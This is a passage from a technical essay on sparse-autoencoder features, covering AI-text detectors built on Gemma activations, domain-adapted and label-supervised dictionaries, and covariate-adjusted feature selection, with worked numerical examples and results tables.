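Each detector takes vectors from layers 7, 13, 17 and 22 of the model. Each of these layers has its own dictionary of 16,384 features, for a total of 65,536. For each feature, the detector keeps only the highest activation on any token of the text, so a telltale phrase counts the same regardless of how long the document is or how often the phrase appears.

The next step filters features by how well their descriptions predict their activations. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small language model from Google, is given snippets from ten documents, grouped by how strongly they activate a feature, and describes the feature in at most 20 words. Given only this description, it then predicts how strongly each of 50 documents activates the feature. The description's score is the rank correlation between the predicted and true strengths, and the filtered detectors use only features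 whose descriptions score above 0.7.

A description can pass this filter and still be too broad. In an informal check, Dugan and colleagues asked language models to turn some descriptions into search patterns. About half of the patterns matched their features almost perfectly, but the others also matched text that didn't activate their features.

The last step is a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. If $h_i$ is the highest activation of feature $i$ and $\beta_i$ its coefficient, the probability that a text is AI-written is

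$$P(\text{AI}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_i \beta_i h_i\Big).$$

Dugan and colleagues chose the penalty so that roughly 30 to 100 features contribute to a typical verdict, few enough for a person to read through.

The main training data comes from a competition at the 2025 COLING conference. It has about 611,000 documents, written by people or by 39 language models, from sources such as Reddit, Wikipedia, student essays and arXiv abstracts. The development set comes from the same pool. The test set is quite different and includes exam essays, texts that a language model has polished or expanded, and texts written partly by people and partly by AI. RAID, a separate benchmark, has 56,000 texts and covers 11 language models.

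### The ranking depends on the data and the measure

The table compares the filtered detectors with the fine-tuned model used without an SAE. All numbers are percentages, and TPR is the true positive rate when at most 5% of human texts are wrongly flagged.

| Data | Measure | BASE-SAE | FT-SAE | FT-MODEL+SAE | Fine-tuned model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLING development | F1 | 89.4 | 91.0 | 96.8 | 98.0 |
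| COLING development | TPR | 75.5 | 81.4 | 96.7 | 98.9 |
| COLING test | F1 | 80.9 | 92.2 | 75.4 | 75.2 |
| COLING test | TPR | 61.3 | 89.2 | 49.1 | 53.2 |
| RAID | F1 | 89.8 | 91.7 | 93.2 | 89.3 |
| RAID | TPR | 78.6 | 84.4 | 64.5 | 74.9 |

FT-MODEL+SAE scores highest by a wide margin on the development set but lowest on the COLING test set, where its F1 is almost 17 points below that of FT-SAE. The order is the same on another held-out COLING set, where F1 is 94.2 for FT-SAE, 88.6 for BASE-SAE and 84.8 for FT-MODEL+SAE.

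On RAID, FT-MODEL+SAE has the best F1 and the worst true positive rate. This can happen when a collection contains far more AI texts than human ones, as RAID may well do because it covers so many models. Suppose there are 10,000 AI texts and 1,000 human ones. A detector that catches 64.5% of the AI texts and flags 5% of the human ones has a precision of 99.2% and an F1 of 78%. With a looser threshold, it might catch 90% of the AI texts but flag 30% of the human ones. Its precision would still be 96.8%, because there are so few human texts to flag, and its F1 would rise to 93%. With equal numbers of human and AI texts, the F1 at the looser threshold would be only 82%.

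For checking student essays, the true positive rate therefore matters more than F1, since a detector can have a high F1 and still make many false accusations. FT-SAE clearly has the best true positive rate of the three on RAID.

Dugan and colleagues also looked at how well each feature predicts authorship by itself. Fine-tuning produced features that were more relevant to the labels on the training distribution, where FT-MODEL+SAE has far more features that are highly predictive than the other two detectors do. On new data, however, its features are no more predictive than theirs.

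### What goes wrong after fine-tuning

Much of the failure comes from the fine-tuned model. Its own F1 falls from 98.0 on the development set to 75.2 on the test set, and the F1 of FT-MODEL+SAE falls from 96.8 to 75.4. The problem doesn't seem to be that the final regression can't use interactions between features. When Dugan and colleagues replaced the regression with XGBoost, a decision-tree method that can, the F1 on the test set was 74.8.

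The fine-tuned model's vectors have also become much simpler. In layer 22, the dictionary for the fine-tuned model has about 7 features active at a time and leaves 5% of the variance unexplained. FT-SAE's dictionary for the same layer of the pretrained model has 74 active features and leaves 14% unexplained. In layer 7 the counts are much closer, at 40 and 49.

One would expect this if the vectors had moved some way towards neural collapse, but it isn't proof, because Dugan and colleagues didn't measure the spread of the vectors within each class. The vectors that were easiest to reconstruct gave the detector that transferred worst, so good reconstruction is weak evidence of usefulness.

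The choice of texts may have made the problem worse, because the dictionary was learned from the same documents the model was fine-tuned on, where collapse tends to be strongest.

The fine-tuned model accounts for only part of the loss, though. In a second experiment, Dugan and colleagues trained the detectors to separate human peer reviews from GPT-4o's, then tested them on reviews by other language models. The table gives true positive rates, again with at most 5% of human reviews flagged.

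| Author of the reviews | BASE-SAE | FT-SAE | FT-MODEL+SAE | Fine-tuned model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.2 | 99.9 | 87.9 | 89.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6 | 99.9 | 73.9 | 96.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 99.0 | 99.9 | 79.8 | 96.5 |

The fine-tuned model alone catches nearly all of Claude's reviews, but FT-MODEL+SAE misses about a quarter of them. The description filter doesn't cause these misses, because the detector catches even fewer reviews without it (52.6%). The loss must occur in the dictionary, the pooling or the regression, but these results don't show which. FT-MODEL+SAE can therefore make new errors in addition to those it inherits from its model.

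### Why the pretrained model does so well

BASE-SAE's good results are perhaps more surprising, because Dugan and colleagues trained only its regression coefficients. They hypothesize that during pretraining the model had already learned features that separate AI text from human text, and that a linear classifier can use them.

They take this idea from Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026), who trained linear probes on the vectors of frozen language models in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*. In a comparison with 16 other detectors across four benchmarks, the probes improved AUC on new kinds of data by up to 11 points. They came close to their best performance with fewer than 100 training texts. Nonlinear probes did worse.

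The probes worked almost as well when Quaremba and colleagues kept only the 100 highest-variance directions out of 4,096 in each layer. According to the variance argument, an SAE may miss a relevant property that barely changes the vectors. For this task, the difference between AI and human text seems large enough in general-purpose vectors that training would favor an SAE that represents it.

Quaremba and colleagues also found that probes trained on different datasets learned closely aligned directions, which would explain why they transfer. But a probe only scores how machine-like a text is. To identify which properties of the text are responsible for the score, a researcher still needs something like an SAE.

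General-purpose features can fail on new data too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) describes a feature that recognised mentions of a living room with an AUC of 0.99. Its AUC dropped to 0.64 on French translations of the texts, because the feature responded to the English phrase.

### The model and the dictionary

The three detectors fill three cells of a two-by-two design. These are their F1 scores on the COLING test set:

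| | General dictionary | In-domain dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 80.9 (BASE-SAE) | 92.2 (FT-SAE) |
| Fine-tuned model | not tested | 75.4 (FT-MODEL+SAE) |

On the test set, changing to the in-domain dictionary adds 11.3 points with the pretrained model, while changing to the fine-tuned model lowers the score by 16.8 points when both models use in-domain dictionaries. Comparing BASE-SAE directly with FT-MODEL+SAE would show only the net drop of 5.5 points and so understate the loss from fine-tuning. On the development set, the same two changes add 1.6 and 5.8 points.

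The benefit of the in-domain dictionary depends heavily on the description filter. Without the filter, BASE-SAE scores 88.9 on the test set and FT-SAE still scores 92.2, so the gap shrinks from 11.3 points to 3.3. The filter accounts for most of the gap because the features it removes matter much more to BASE-SAE's score than to FT-SAE's. About 43,500 of FT-SAE's features have descriptions that score above 0.7, compared with about 33,600 of BASE-SAE's.

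This may be partly because Dugan and colleagues write and score the descriptions on the task's own training texts. A general dictionary has features for things that rarely come up in those texts, and it is hard to write a good description from a few weak examples. The ready-made dictionary is probably good enough for someone who only wants predictions, but continued training on the task's texts looks much more worthwhile for a researcher who wants to interpret the features.

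The cost of the fine-tuned model hardly depends on the filter. It is 16.1 points without it.

The untested combination is the fine-tuned model with Gemma Scope's original dictionaries. If it did well on new text, the problem would be in adapting the dictionary to the fine-tuned model's vectors. If it did badly, the vectors might have lost the information, or the old dictionaries might no longer fit them, as happened with CLIP after ordinary fine-tuning. Without this test, it is unclear whether an in-domain dictionary helps a fine-tuned model as much as it helps a pretrained one.

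The study also tests only one language model, which Dugan and colleagues list as a limitation, and fine-tunes it in only one way. They kept the version with the lowest loss on the development set, which comes from the same pool as the training data. Penalising changes to CLIP's vectors during fine-tuning made it much more accurate on shifted data, and a detector trained that way might also transfer better.

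### Editing a feature out of the text

To test whether the descriptions correctly explain a detector's predictions, which accuracy doesn't show, Dugan and colleagues compared two ways of removing a feature. The first is to delete it from the regression, which lowers the score by exactly $\beta_i h_i$. The second is to have Gemini rewrite the text to remove whatever the description mentions and keep everything else the same.

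If the rewrite changes the activations from $h$ to $h'$, the score falls by

$$\sum_j \beta_j\,(h_j - h'_j).$$

When the rewrite removes feature $i$ completely and affects no other feature, this sum is also $\beta_i h_i$. A close match between the two therefore suggests that the description captures what the feature responds to. The test used 500 human and 500 AI documents from each dataset, with up to 50 features per document. For the filtered detectors, the table gives the rank correlation between the predicted and observed effects and how often they had the same sign.

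| | BASE-SAE | FT-SAE | FT-MODEL+SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLING, correlation | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| COLING, same sign | 59.9% | 80.8% | 73.2% |
| Peer reviews, correlation | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Peer reviews, same sign | 89.2% | 92.4% | 99.1% |

On COLING, the correlations are higher for the task-trained model, FT-MODEL+SAE. This is its best result in the study outside its training distribution, though the signs agree more often for FT-SAE. On peer reviews, the three correlations are nearly equal.

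Some of the difference on COLING arises because many of the most common features in the pretrained model's dictionaries respond to punctuation or the ends of sentences, which no sensible rewrite can remove. For example, one BASE-SAE feature responds to full stops and apostrophes. Deleting it from the regression lowers the score by 0.37 on average, but the rewrites barely changed its activation, and the score went up by 0.12. This result counts against BASE-SAE even though its description of the feature may be accurate.

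For FT-MODEL+SAE, the rewrites removed more of the targeted feature but also disturbed the other features about twice as much. Deleting one feature that responds to capitalised words lowers the score by 0.23, while rewriting the text to remove that feature lowered the score by 1.60, presumably because the rewrites changed so much else. A rank correlation can be high even when individual predictions are this far off.

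The test also applies only to the regression that Dugan and colleagues fitted to the features, so it doesn't show whether the fine-tuned model's own output depends on those features.

In another test, Dugan and colleagues rewrote whole documents. The results suggest that the lists of features cover most of what determines the detectors' classifications.

### Which detector relies on the subject of the text?

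A detector can do well by recognising where a text comes from instead of how it is written. If most of the recipes in a training set were AI-written, for example, a feature for recipes would predict authorship. These are some of the features with the largest average effects on COLING, among those with descriptions that score above 0.85:

| Detector | Evidence for AI | Evidence for a human |
|---|---|---|
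| BASE-SAE | code brackets (+0.60), HTML input attributes (+0.56), "conclusion" headings (+0.54), software licences (+0.52) | Chinese punctuation (−1.17), scrambled characters (−0.61) |
| FT-SAE | stock phrases such as "As an AI language model" (+0.99), research terminology (+0.91) | commas at the start of a line (−1.56), placeholders for web addresses (−0.95) |
| FT-MODEL+SAE | "the" (+0.87), "on" (+0.86), characters' actions in fiction (+0.80), instructions in how-to guides (+0.64) | personal narratives and conversational phrases (−1.83), "such as" (−1.23), scientific vocabulary (−0.88) |

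FT-SAE's list has stock phrases at the top, while BASE-SAE's has HTML and software licences. Both lists come from the same pretrained model's vectors and differ only in the dictionary, so this contrast can't be evidence about the model. Dugan and colleagues nevertheless use it to suggest that detectors built on the pretrained model's representations may rely more on domain shortcuts than on style.

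The difference more likely comes from the dictionaries' training data. Gemma Scope was trained on general text, in which code and licences are common. The COLING texts contain a great deal of AI output, so a phrase like "As an AI language model" occurs often enough in them that giving it a feature lowers reconstruction error.

The remark would need support from the comparison between FT-SAE and FT-MODEL+SAE, which doesn't favour fine-tuning. Further down its list, FT-MODEL+SAE has features for arXiv links, football and tennis commentary, feedback in peer reviews, and Wikipedia's category labels. The training data includes stories, how-to guides, arXiv abstracts, peer reviews and Wikipedia.

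In one of the worked examples, FT-MODEL+SAE correctly gives a human-written summary of peer reviews only an 8% probability of being AI-written. The largest reason for the low probability is the feature for peer-review feedback, which contributes −1.26. Without it, the probability would be 24%. The feature could contribute just as much for an AI-written summary of the same reviews, because the subject is the same.

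FT-SAE's main feature seems to be about style, but it is broader than its description. In a Llama 3 text about a newborn with anaemia, it is active on "Please note that", although nobody has asked the model a personal question. It contributes 2.10 to a total score of 2.14, so without it the detector's confidence would fall from 89% to about 50%. A cue like this probably works for many chatbots, at least until their developers train them to stop using such phrases.

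These lists are only a rough guide to what a detector depends on. If the averages include only the texts that activate a feature, as seems likely, a feature for HTML attributes could have a large average effect but activate on very few texts. Features can also cancel each other out. FT-MODEL+SAE has a second feature for "such as", from another layer, that counts as evidence for AI (+0.49), and the same words will often activate both.

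BASE-SAE beats FT-MODEL+SAE on the COLING test set, so the accuracy results don't suggest that the pretrained model is more prone to shortcuts either. But Dugan and colleagues point out that the training and test data share sources such as arXiv and Wikipedia, so some cues about the source may still work on the test set.

Earlier work also found that the pretrained model's features capture more than subject matter. In *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma-2-2B's features on the same COLING data and sorted the useful ones into discourse, style and "noise", meaning unnatural artefacts in the text.

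### Are formatting cues spurious?

Nearly all of the strongest features for peer reviews respond to small details of wording and formatting. Besides the double colons, there is a feature for an opening square bracket like the one that begins a list in code. It is active in 7 human reviews and more than 22,000 by Llama. Evidence for a human author includes "I" at the start of a sentence and hedges such as "seems".

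Kantamneni and colleagues had found something similar in a dataset of texts by people and ChatGPT. One feature separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, although it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. They found that the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human texts in a space, and concluded that the feature probably reflected a spurious correlation.

Dugan and colleagues read them as recommending the removal of all formatting features, but would themselves keep the quirks that AI text shows across contexts and let the people who run a detector decide case by case.

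Their criterion seems right, but applying it requires knowing where a cue came from. A space at the end of a text is probably an artifact of how the human texts were collected. The square bracket might be an artifact too, if Llama's reviews were stored as lists and nobody removed the brackets. The placeholders for web addresses in the COLING data almost certainly come from processing, since people don't type "URL_0" to share a link. All three COLING detectors treat these placeholders as evidence for a human author.

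The double-colon feature is harder to interpret. Dugan and colleagues put the same bold section headings into human and AI reviews so that the detectors would depend less on formatting, but the feature still raises GPT-4o's scores by 0.67 on average. GPT-4o may tend to use double colons in general, or only in response to the particular prompt that produced these reviews.

The near-perfect scores on peer reviews don't settle this. Even gram2vec, a simple system that counts features such as punctuation marks and parts of speech, has an F1 of 99.6 on GPT-4o's reviews. When trained only on those, it also detects 99.7% of Claude's reviews and 98.1% of Gemini's, while flagging at most 5% of human reviews. So reviews from all three models share some surface cues. But all of these reviews come from one benchmark, so the shared cues may come from its prompts or processing rather than from how the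 models write. Testing on reviews that other people generated with their own prompts would help distinguish these explanations.

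## Designs between the two

Dugan and colleagues found that fine-tuning the model made the detector worse on most new text, while training the dictionary further on the task's texts made it better. This suggests keeping the model general-purpose and introducing the task later. A researcher can train the dictionary on texts from the task's domain, add labels to the dictionary's loss, or keep both the model and the dictionary unchanged and select features more carefully.

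### Changing the dictionary's texts

A dictionary learns features for whatever is common in its training texts. Suppose an illness comes up in 0.01% of general texts and 1% of medical ones. By the variance argument, leaving it out adds about 99 times as much error on the medical texts, even if the model represents it identically in both. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an earlier study in which the language model Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but a general dictionary of 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them.

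O'Neill and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models, using about 195,000 medical questions (roughly 50 million tokens), mostly from entrance and licensing exams. They put all the questions into one format so that the SAEs wouldn't need many features for layout. They compared these SAEs with Gemma Scope's, which were trained on general text.

At the same number of active features, the share of variance explained was about 15–20% higher for the medical dictionaries. They also did less damage to the language model's predictions when their reconstructions replaced its vectors. The measure is

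$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}},$$

where $L$ is the model's loss at predicting words, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss with all the vectors set to zero. If the loss is normally 2, rises to 2.5 with the reconstructions and would be 12 with zeros, the SAE recovers 95%.

These gains are expected from dictionaries that cover only one kind of text. They show that a dictionary can specialise, but the study has no target variable, so it can't show that the extra features help explain an outcome.

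O'Neill and colleagues also examined the reconstruction error. If a dictionary has no direction for a property, that property's contribution stays in the error, and a linear function of the original vector can predict it. The medical dictionaries' errors were less predictable than Gemma Scope's, and O'Neill and colleagues take this as a sign that the medical dictionaries miss less. But this partly repeats the first result, because an SAE that always returned zero, for example, would have an error equal to the original vector, which a linear function can predict perfectly.

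The features themselves are better evidence. The medical dictionary's examples include taste sensations, infectious mononucleosis and fractures of the femur, while Gemma Scope's include the words "often" and "get" and the articles "a" and "an". The descriptions of the listed features have an average F1 of 0.95 for both dictionaries, so description fidelity doesn't capture the difference a doctor would care about. The examples are selected, though, and even the medical list has a feature for "lapse", as in "prolapse". O'Neill and colleagues also mention human evaluations and steering experiments but give no results for either.

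### A dictionary for chat data

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* cautions that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks. In a 2025 post from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues studied one such task, detecting harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests with jailbreaks (text added to get around the chatbot's refusals). They used 4,046 training prompts and 3,850 test prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that did not appear in training. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

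A linear probe on the chat model's original vectors was almost perfect, even on the new prompts. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training prompts. About 20 features together fit them and also worked on held-out prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts.

The first dictionaries came from Gemma Scope and were trained on the chat model's vectors for ordinary pretraining text formatted as user messages. Smith and colleagues suspected that these dictionaries lacked features specific to chat, so they trained them further on real conversations with the model. This closed only about half the gap between the dictionaries and the linear probe. New dictionaries trained entirely on chat data did about as well. Adding the probe's training prompts to the training data made no significant difference, although the results were noisy.

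This last result seems to conflict with the 11.3-point gain in F1 on new text from Dugan and colleagues' in-domain dictionary. But Smith and colleagues' dictionaries had already adapted to chat, so training on a few thousand more prompts may have added little. Most of the 11.3-point gain also depended on the description filter.

Part of the remaining gap comes from information the SAE loses. Probes trained on its reconstructions did worse on new prompts than probes trained on the original vectors. Training on the right texts therefore doesn't guarantee that a dictionary keeps the relevant property, because the property may still change the vectors too little for the dictionary to capture it.

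Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, disputes that this test measures how complete a dictionary is. He argues that even if an SAE perfectly decomposed the vectors into concepts, a classifier using a few of those concepts might not generalise better than one using the whole vector. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a gap this large still implies that the SAEs failed to find the right concepts.

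This evaluation, like those that Peng and colleagues discuss, uses a concept chosen in advance, so it doesn't test discovery. The dictionaries did help Smith and colleagues find a difference they weren't looking for between the harmful and harmless prompts in an early version of the data. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so one of the features that best separated the two groups responded to question marks. Smith and colleagues removed such differences before the comparison, which also kept the linear probe from learning them. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simple methods without SAEs can find spurious correlations about as well.

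### Adding labels to the dictionary's loss

An in-domain dictionary still has no reason to favour properties that affect the outcome over others that are just as common. Adding a prediction term to its loss gives it one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1 + \alpha\,\ell\big(y,\ g(z)\big).$$

Here $g$ is a small prediction head, such as a linear layer, that predicts the target variable $y$ from the activations, and $\ell$ is its error. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much prediction counts relative to reconstruction and sparsity.

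The earlier example of the variance argument shows the effect of $\alpha$. The task property has a scale of 1, the irrelevant property has a scale of 3, and each occurs in 10% of texts. Let $y$ be 1 when the task property is present and 0 otherwise, and measure the prediction error by its square. With room for only one feature, and leaving the L1 term aside, the total losses are:

| Property with a feature | Reconstruction error | Prediction error | Total, $\alpha = 0$ | Total, $\alpha = 8$ | Total, $\alpha = 20$ |
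|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 1.89 |
| Task | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

At $\alpha = 0$, this is an ordinary SAE, and it favors the irrelevant property. Above $\alpha = 8$, it favors the task property, even though the vectors are the same. The labels can therefore help the SAE find a relevant property that the model represents only weakly, but not one that is absent from the vectors.

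A very large $\alpha$ can again lead the SAE to merge different causes of low ratings, such as food poisoning and dishonest billing, into one feature. Only the reconstruction term rewards separating them, and its relative influence shrinks as $\alpha$ grows. In the limit, a single feature that acts as a linear probe for low ratings would be enough.

Mairal and colleagues controlled the same trade-off with $\mu$, and here too the researcher can undo a merger by lowering $\alpha$ and retraining the dictionary. But a large dictionary can also fit chance patterns in the labels, whereas with an ordinary SAE only the selection step can. The researcher therefore needs to check a feature's link to the outcome on texts that the dictionary didn't train on.

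Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use almost exactly this loss, with $\alpha = 0.1$, in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*. Their vectors come from a small network that plays a game of sorting shapes into four buckets under one of two hidden rules. The network's only feedback is whether the game accepts each move. The SAE's prediction head is trained to reproduce the network's scores for the possible moves, so the target variable is the network's behaviour.

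Some features correspond to strategies that nobody had labelled. One is active at the start of a game, when the network puts a circle in bucket 1. This move is right under only one of the rules and succeeds about half the time, so it seems to test a guess about which rule applies. The prediction term may have helped the SAE find this feature, but Tan and colleagues report no SAE trained without that term. The network had also trained on the game, so its vectors might have made the strategy easy to find anyway.

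Their summary scores also need careful interpretation. For each bucket, they took every feature that is at least 80% precise, meaning that the network chooses that bucket in at least 80% of the decisions where the feature is active. At least one of these features was active in every decision for that bucket. But counting a decision whenever any of them was active lowered the average precision to 51%, because each feature added its own false positives.

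### Labels for concepts that are already known

In the loss above, $y$ is the outcome. Other supervised SAEs use labels for concepts the researcher named in advance. For headlines, this would mean marking which ones are phrased as questions instead of which ones got more clicks. Such labels can produce a cleaner feature for questions, but they can't reveal that some property nobody thought of also affects clicks. Outcome labels can reveal such a property because training on them favors any feature that helps predict clicks.

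Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, reserve one feature for each named concept and leave the others free. They fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 to answer questions about 1,000 invented people, froze it, and trained an SAE on its vectors. Six reserved features stood for the kinds of fact a question could ask about, such as a birth date or a university, alongside 10,000 free features. The SAE first learned to reconstruct the vectors in the usual way. Yang and colleagues then trained it further with the loss

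$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} + \lambda_1\,\mathrm{CE}(z_c, r) + \lambda_2\,\lVert\mathrm{corr}(z_c, z_f)\rVert_F^2 + \lambda_3\,\mathrm{CE}\big(V(z_c), a\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}}$ is the usual reconstruction and L1 loss, and CE is cross-entropy, a standard classification loss. The reserved features are in $z_c$ and the free ones in $z_f$. The $\lambda_1$ term makes the reserved feature for the question's concept $r$ the most active. The $\lambda_2$ term penalises correlations between reserved and free features, to keep the free features from also encoding the concept. The $\lambda_3$ term trains a small classifier $V$ to predict the answer $a$ from the reserved features alone.

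On layer 6, the correct reserved feature was the most active on every test question and on 91% of questions with unfamiliar wording. Yang and colleagues could also use the features to change the model's answers. When they added the university feature's direction to the vector for a question about a birth date, GPT-2 answered "Wesleyan University". Such swaps gave the right answer for the new concept 84.7% of the time, though the abstract gives 94.8%.

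Removing the $\lambda_2$ term cut successful swaps to 4.6%, even though the right feature was still the most active on 69% of the unfamiliar questions. A feature can therefore track a concept well without giving much control over the model's answer.

The quality of the reserved features is also a poor guide to the quality of the rest of the dictionary. When Yang and colleagues skipped the ordinary SAE training and used the full loss from the start, the reserved features were about as accurate on held-out questions (97% compared with 95%), but the reconstruction error was 61% higher. The higher error would matter to anyone looking for unknown concepts, because they would have to search the free features.

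El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, leave no features free. They wrote about 1,500 prompts for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 from a list of concepts such as blond hair, a coffee cup and being on horseback. Their method has no encoder. Each concept gets a block of ten numbers, which is the same for every prompt that contains the concept and is set to zero for all others. If $Y$ holds these codes and $X$ the prompts' embeddings, training adjusts the nonzero numbers and the decoder to minimise

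$$\lVert X - W\sigma(Y)\rVert_2,$$

where $\sigma$ is a function such as ReLU. The labels determine which numbers can be nonzero, so the loss needs neither an L1 penalty nor a prediction term.

Replacing the block for brown hair with the one for blond hair changed the hair colour in every image El Harzli and colleagues inspected (more than 50), though some edits also changed other parts of the image. The method is useful for editing, but it can't discover anything outside the list. If every prompt about riding on horseback also included a sunset that nobody had listed, the sunset would probably become part of the horseback block.

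Concept labels might still help a search for unknown causes indirectly. If the reserved features accounted for everything the researcher already knew about, and the free features were uncorrelated with them, the researcher could regress the outcome on the free features to look for other predictors. Yang and colleagues don't try this. It is simpler to account for known properties at the selection step.

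### Selecting features within topics

*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* changes only the regression in the HypotheSAEs method. The researcher supplies one or more covariates (known properties of each text, such as its topic), and the regression looks for features that predict the outcome among texts with the same covariate values.

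Suppose a website publishes 1,000 articles, each with a single headline, and counts an article as popular if it gets enough clicks. One SAE feature is active on headlines that ask a question:

| Topic | Headline | Articles | Popular | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | question | 400 | 220 | 55% |
| Celebrities | no question | 100 | 65 | 65% |
| Politics | question | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| Politics | no question | 400 | 100 | 25% |

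Within each topic, articles with questions are popular 10 percentage points less often than articles without them. But writers use questions more often for celebrity articles, which are more popular anyway, so overall 235 of the 500 articles with questions are popular (47%), compared with 165 of the other 500 (33%). Without an L1 penalty, a regression on this feature would give it a coefficient of +0.14, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that questions attract readers. Upworthy's experiments avoid this problem by comparing headlines for the same article.

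One solution is to subtract averages within each topic. If article $i$ belongs to topic $g$, the regression uses

$$\tilde{z}_i = z_i - \bar{z}_g, \qquad \tilde{y}_i = y_i - \bar{y}_g$$

instead of the original activation and outcome. For celebrity articles, the average activation is 0.8 and the average outcome is 0.57, so a popular article with a question has the values 0.2 and 0.43. The subtraction removes the differences between topics, and the coefficient becomes −0.10.

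If one topic is much rarer than the other, the common topic can still dominate the choice of features. To prevent this, the method can weight each article by the inverse of its topic's frequency. With 900 political articles and 100 about celebrities, each celebrity article would count nine times as much as each political one.

Subtracting averages fails when a feature has opposite effects in different topics. Suppose that questions raise popularity by 10 points for celebrity articles and lower it by 10 for political ones. With equal numbers of articles and the same share of questions in each topic, the effects cancel. The alternative is to add interactions, which let a feature's coefficient depend on the topic:

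$$\eta = Z\beta + C\delta + \sum_p (Z \odot C_p)\,\gamma_p.$$

The prediction $\eta$ depends on the features $Z$, the covariates $C$, and the product of every feature with every covariate $C_p$. If $C$ is 1 for celebrity articles and 0 for political ones, the question feature has a coefficient of $\beta = -0.10$ on its own and $\gamma = 0.20$ on its product with $C$. The method ranks features by the larger of $|\beta|$ and $|\gamma|$, so it can select the question feature.

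The three researchers who developed these methods tested them on summaries of congressional bills, where they could build in the true differences between two groups of texts. In one test, the differences that mattered were in rare topics. In the other, their direction reversed between two periods. The scores are F1 between the recovered hypotheses and the true ones, averaged over ten runs:

| Selection method | Rare topics | Reversed direction |
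|---|---|---|
| Ordinary L1 regression | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Subtracted averages with weights | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Interactions | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Description from the true groups | 0.68 | 0.79 |

The last row gives a rough ceiling, because there a language model saw examples from the correct groups and only had to describe the difference. Each method helped only with the problem it was designed for. Interactions are more general in principle, but they add many columns to the regression. When a topic is rare, most entries in its columns are zero, which makes the coefficients hard to estimate.

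The evidence from real data is encouraging but limited. In one test, the outcome was how well teachers dealt with pupils' mistakes in maths lessons, and the covariate was how much they had to manage behaviour. The ordinary regression selected a feature for enforcing compliance, while the version that subtracts averages and applies weights selected one for asking pupils to explain concepts to one another. Across these lessons and speeches in Congress, experts rated the helpfulness of hypotheses unique to the new method at 3.10 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.50 for those unique to the old one. But each method produced only five unique hypotheses, and only two experts rated each dataset.

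Covariates can correct only for properties that the researcher thinks of and can measure. They can also remove part of the effect being studied. For example, food poisoning makes customers disappointed, so comparing only reviews that express similar disappointment would hide much of its effect on ratings. Very narrow groups may also contain too few texts to compare.

### Cost, labels and reuse

These designs act on different steps, so a researcher can combine them. Their costs and risks differ considerably:

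| | In-domain dictionary | Labels in the loss | Selection with covariates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training needed | a new or adapted SAE | a new or adapted SAE, perhaps several to choose $\alpha$ | a regression |
| Labels needed | outcomes, for selection only | outcomes or named concepts for the SAE's training texts | outcomes and covariates, for selection only |
| Reuse for another outcome | yes, within the domain | limited if the labels are outcomes | the SAE, yes; the selection, no |
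| Risk of returning the label in disguise | moderate | high with outcome labels and a large $\alpha$ | moderate, and lower with suitable covariates |

For anyone who already has a dictionary, covariates take the least work to try, and replacing an unsuccessful choice requires only another regression. Adapting a dictionary takes more computation but no extra labels, and the adapted dictionary can be used to study other outcomes in the same domain. O'Neill and colleagues could use their dictionary to study diagnoses, exam difficulty or anything else recorded with medical text.

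It is harder to estimate how many labels are needed when the loss uses them. El Harzli and colleagues needed only 1,500 prompts and about 12 minutes on one graphics card, but they knew exactly which concepts each prompt contained. An SAE that also has to reconstruct varied natural text may need far more texts than anyone has labelled. A researcher could train it to reconstruct all the texts and apply the prediction term only to the labelled ones, much as Mairal and colleagues' mixture uses unlabelled images.

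Even a dictionary trained without the outcome can contain a feature that largely restates the label. Restaurant reviews vary a lot in overall tone, so an in-domain dictionary will probably have a feature for disappointment, and the regression may well select it because it predicts low ratings. But the dictionary can still have a separate feature for food poisoning, and the researcher can exclude the disappointment feature and rerun the regression. If a large $\alpha$ has merged the complaints into one feature, excluding that feature removes food poisoning too.

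## How to test whether a feature is relevant

Each of the four meanings of "relevant" needs its own test, and two of these tests have a built-in bias toward task-trained representations.

| Claim | Test | Built-in advantage |
|---|---|---|
| It predicts the outcome | Held-out data, with a correction for multiple tests | Task-trained, if the test data share the training data's quirks |
| A model relies on it | Deletion inside the model | Task-trained, because a general-purpose model doesn't predict the outcome |
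| The link holds elsewhere | Data from a new source | Neither |
| It helps explain the outcome | Blind expert ratings or a new experiment | Neither, if only the descriptions are compared |

### Prediction on held-out data

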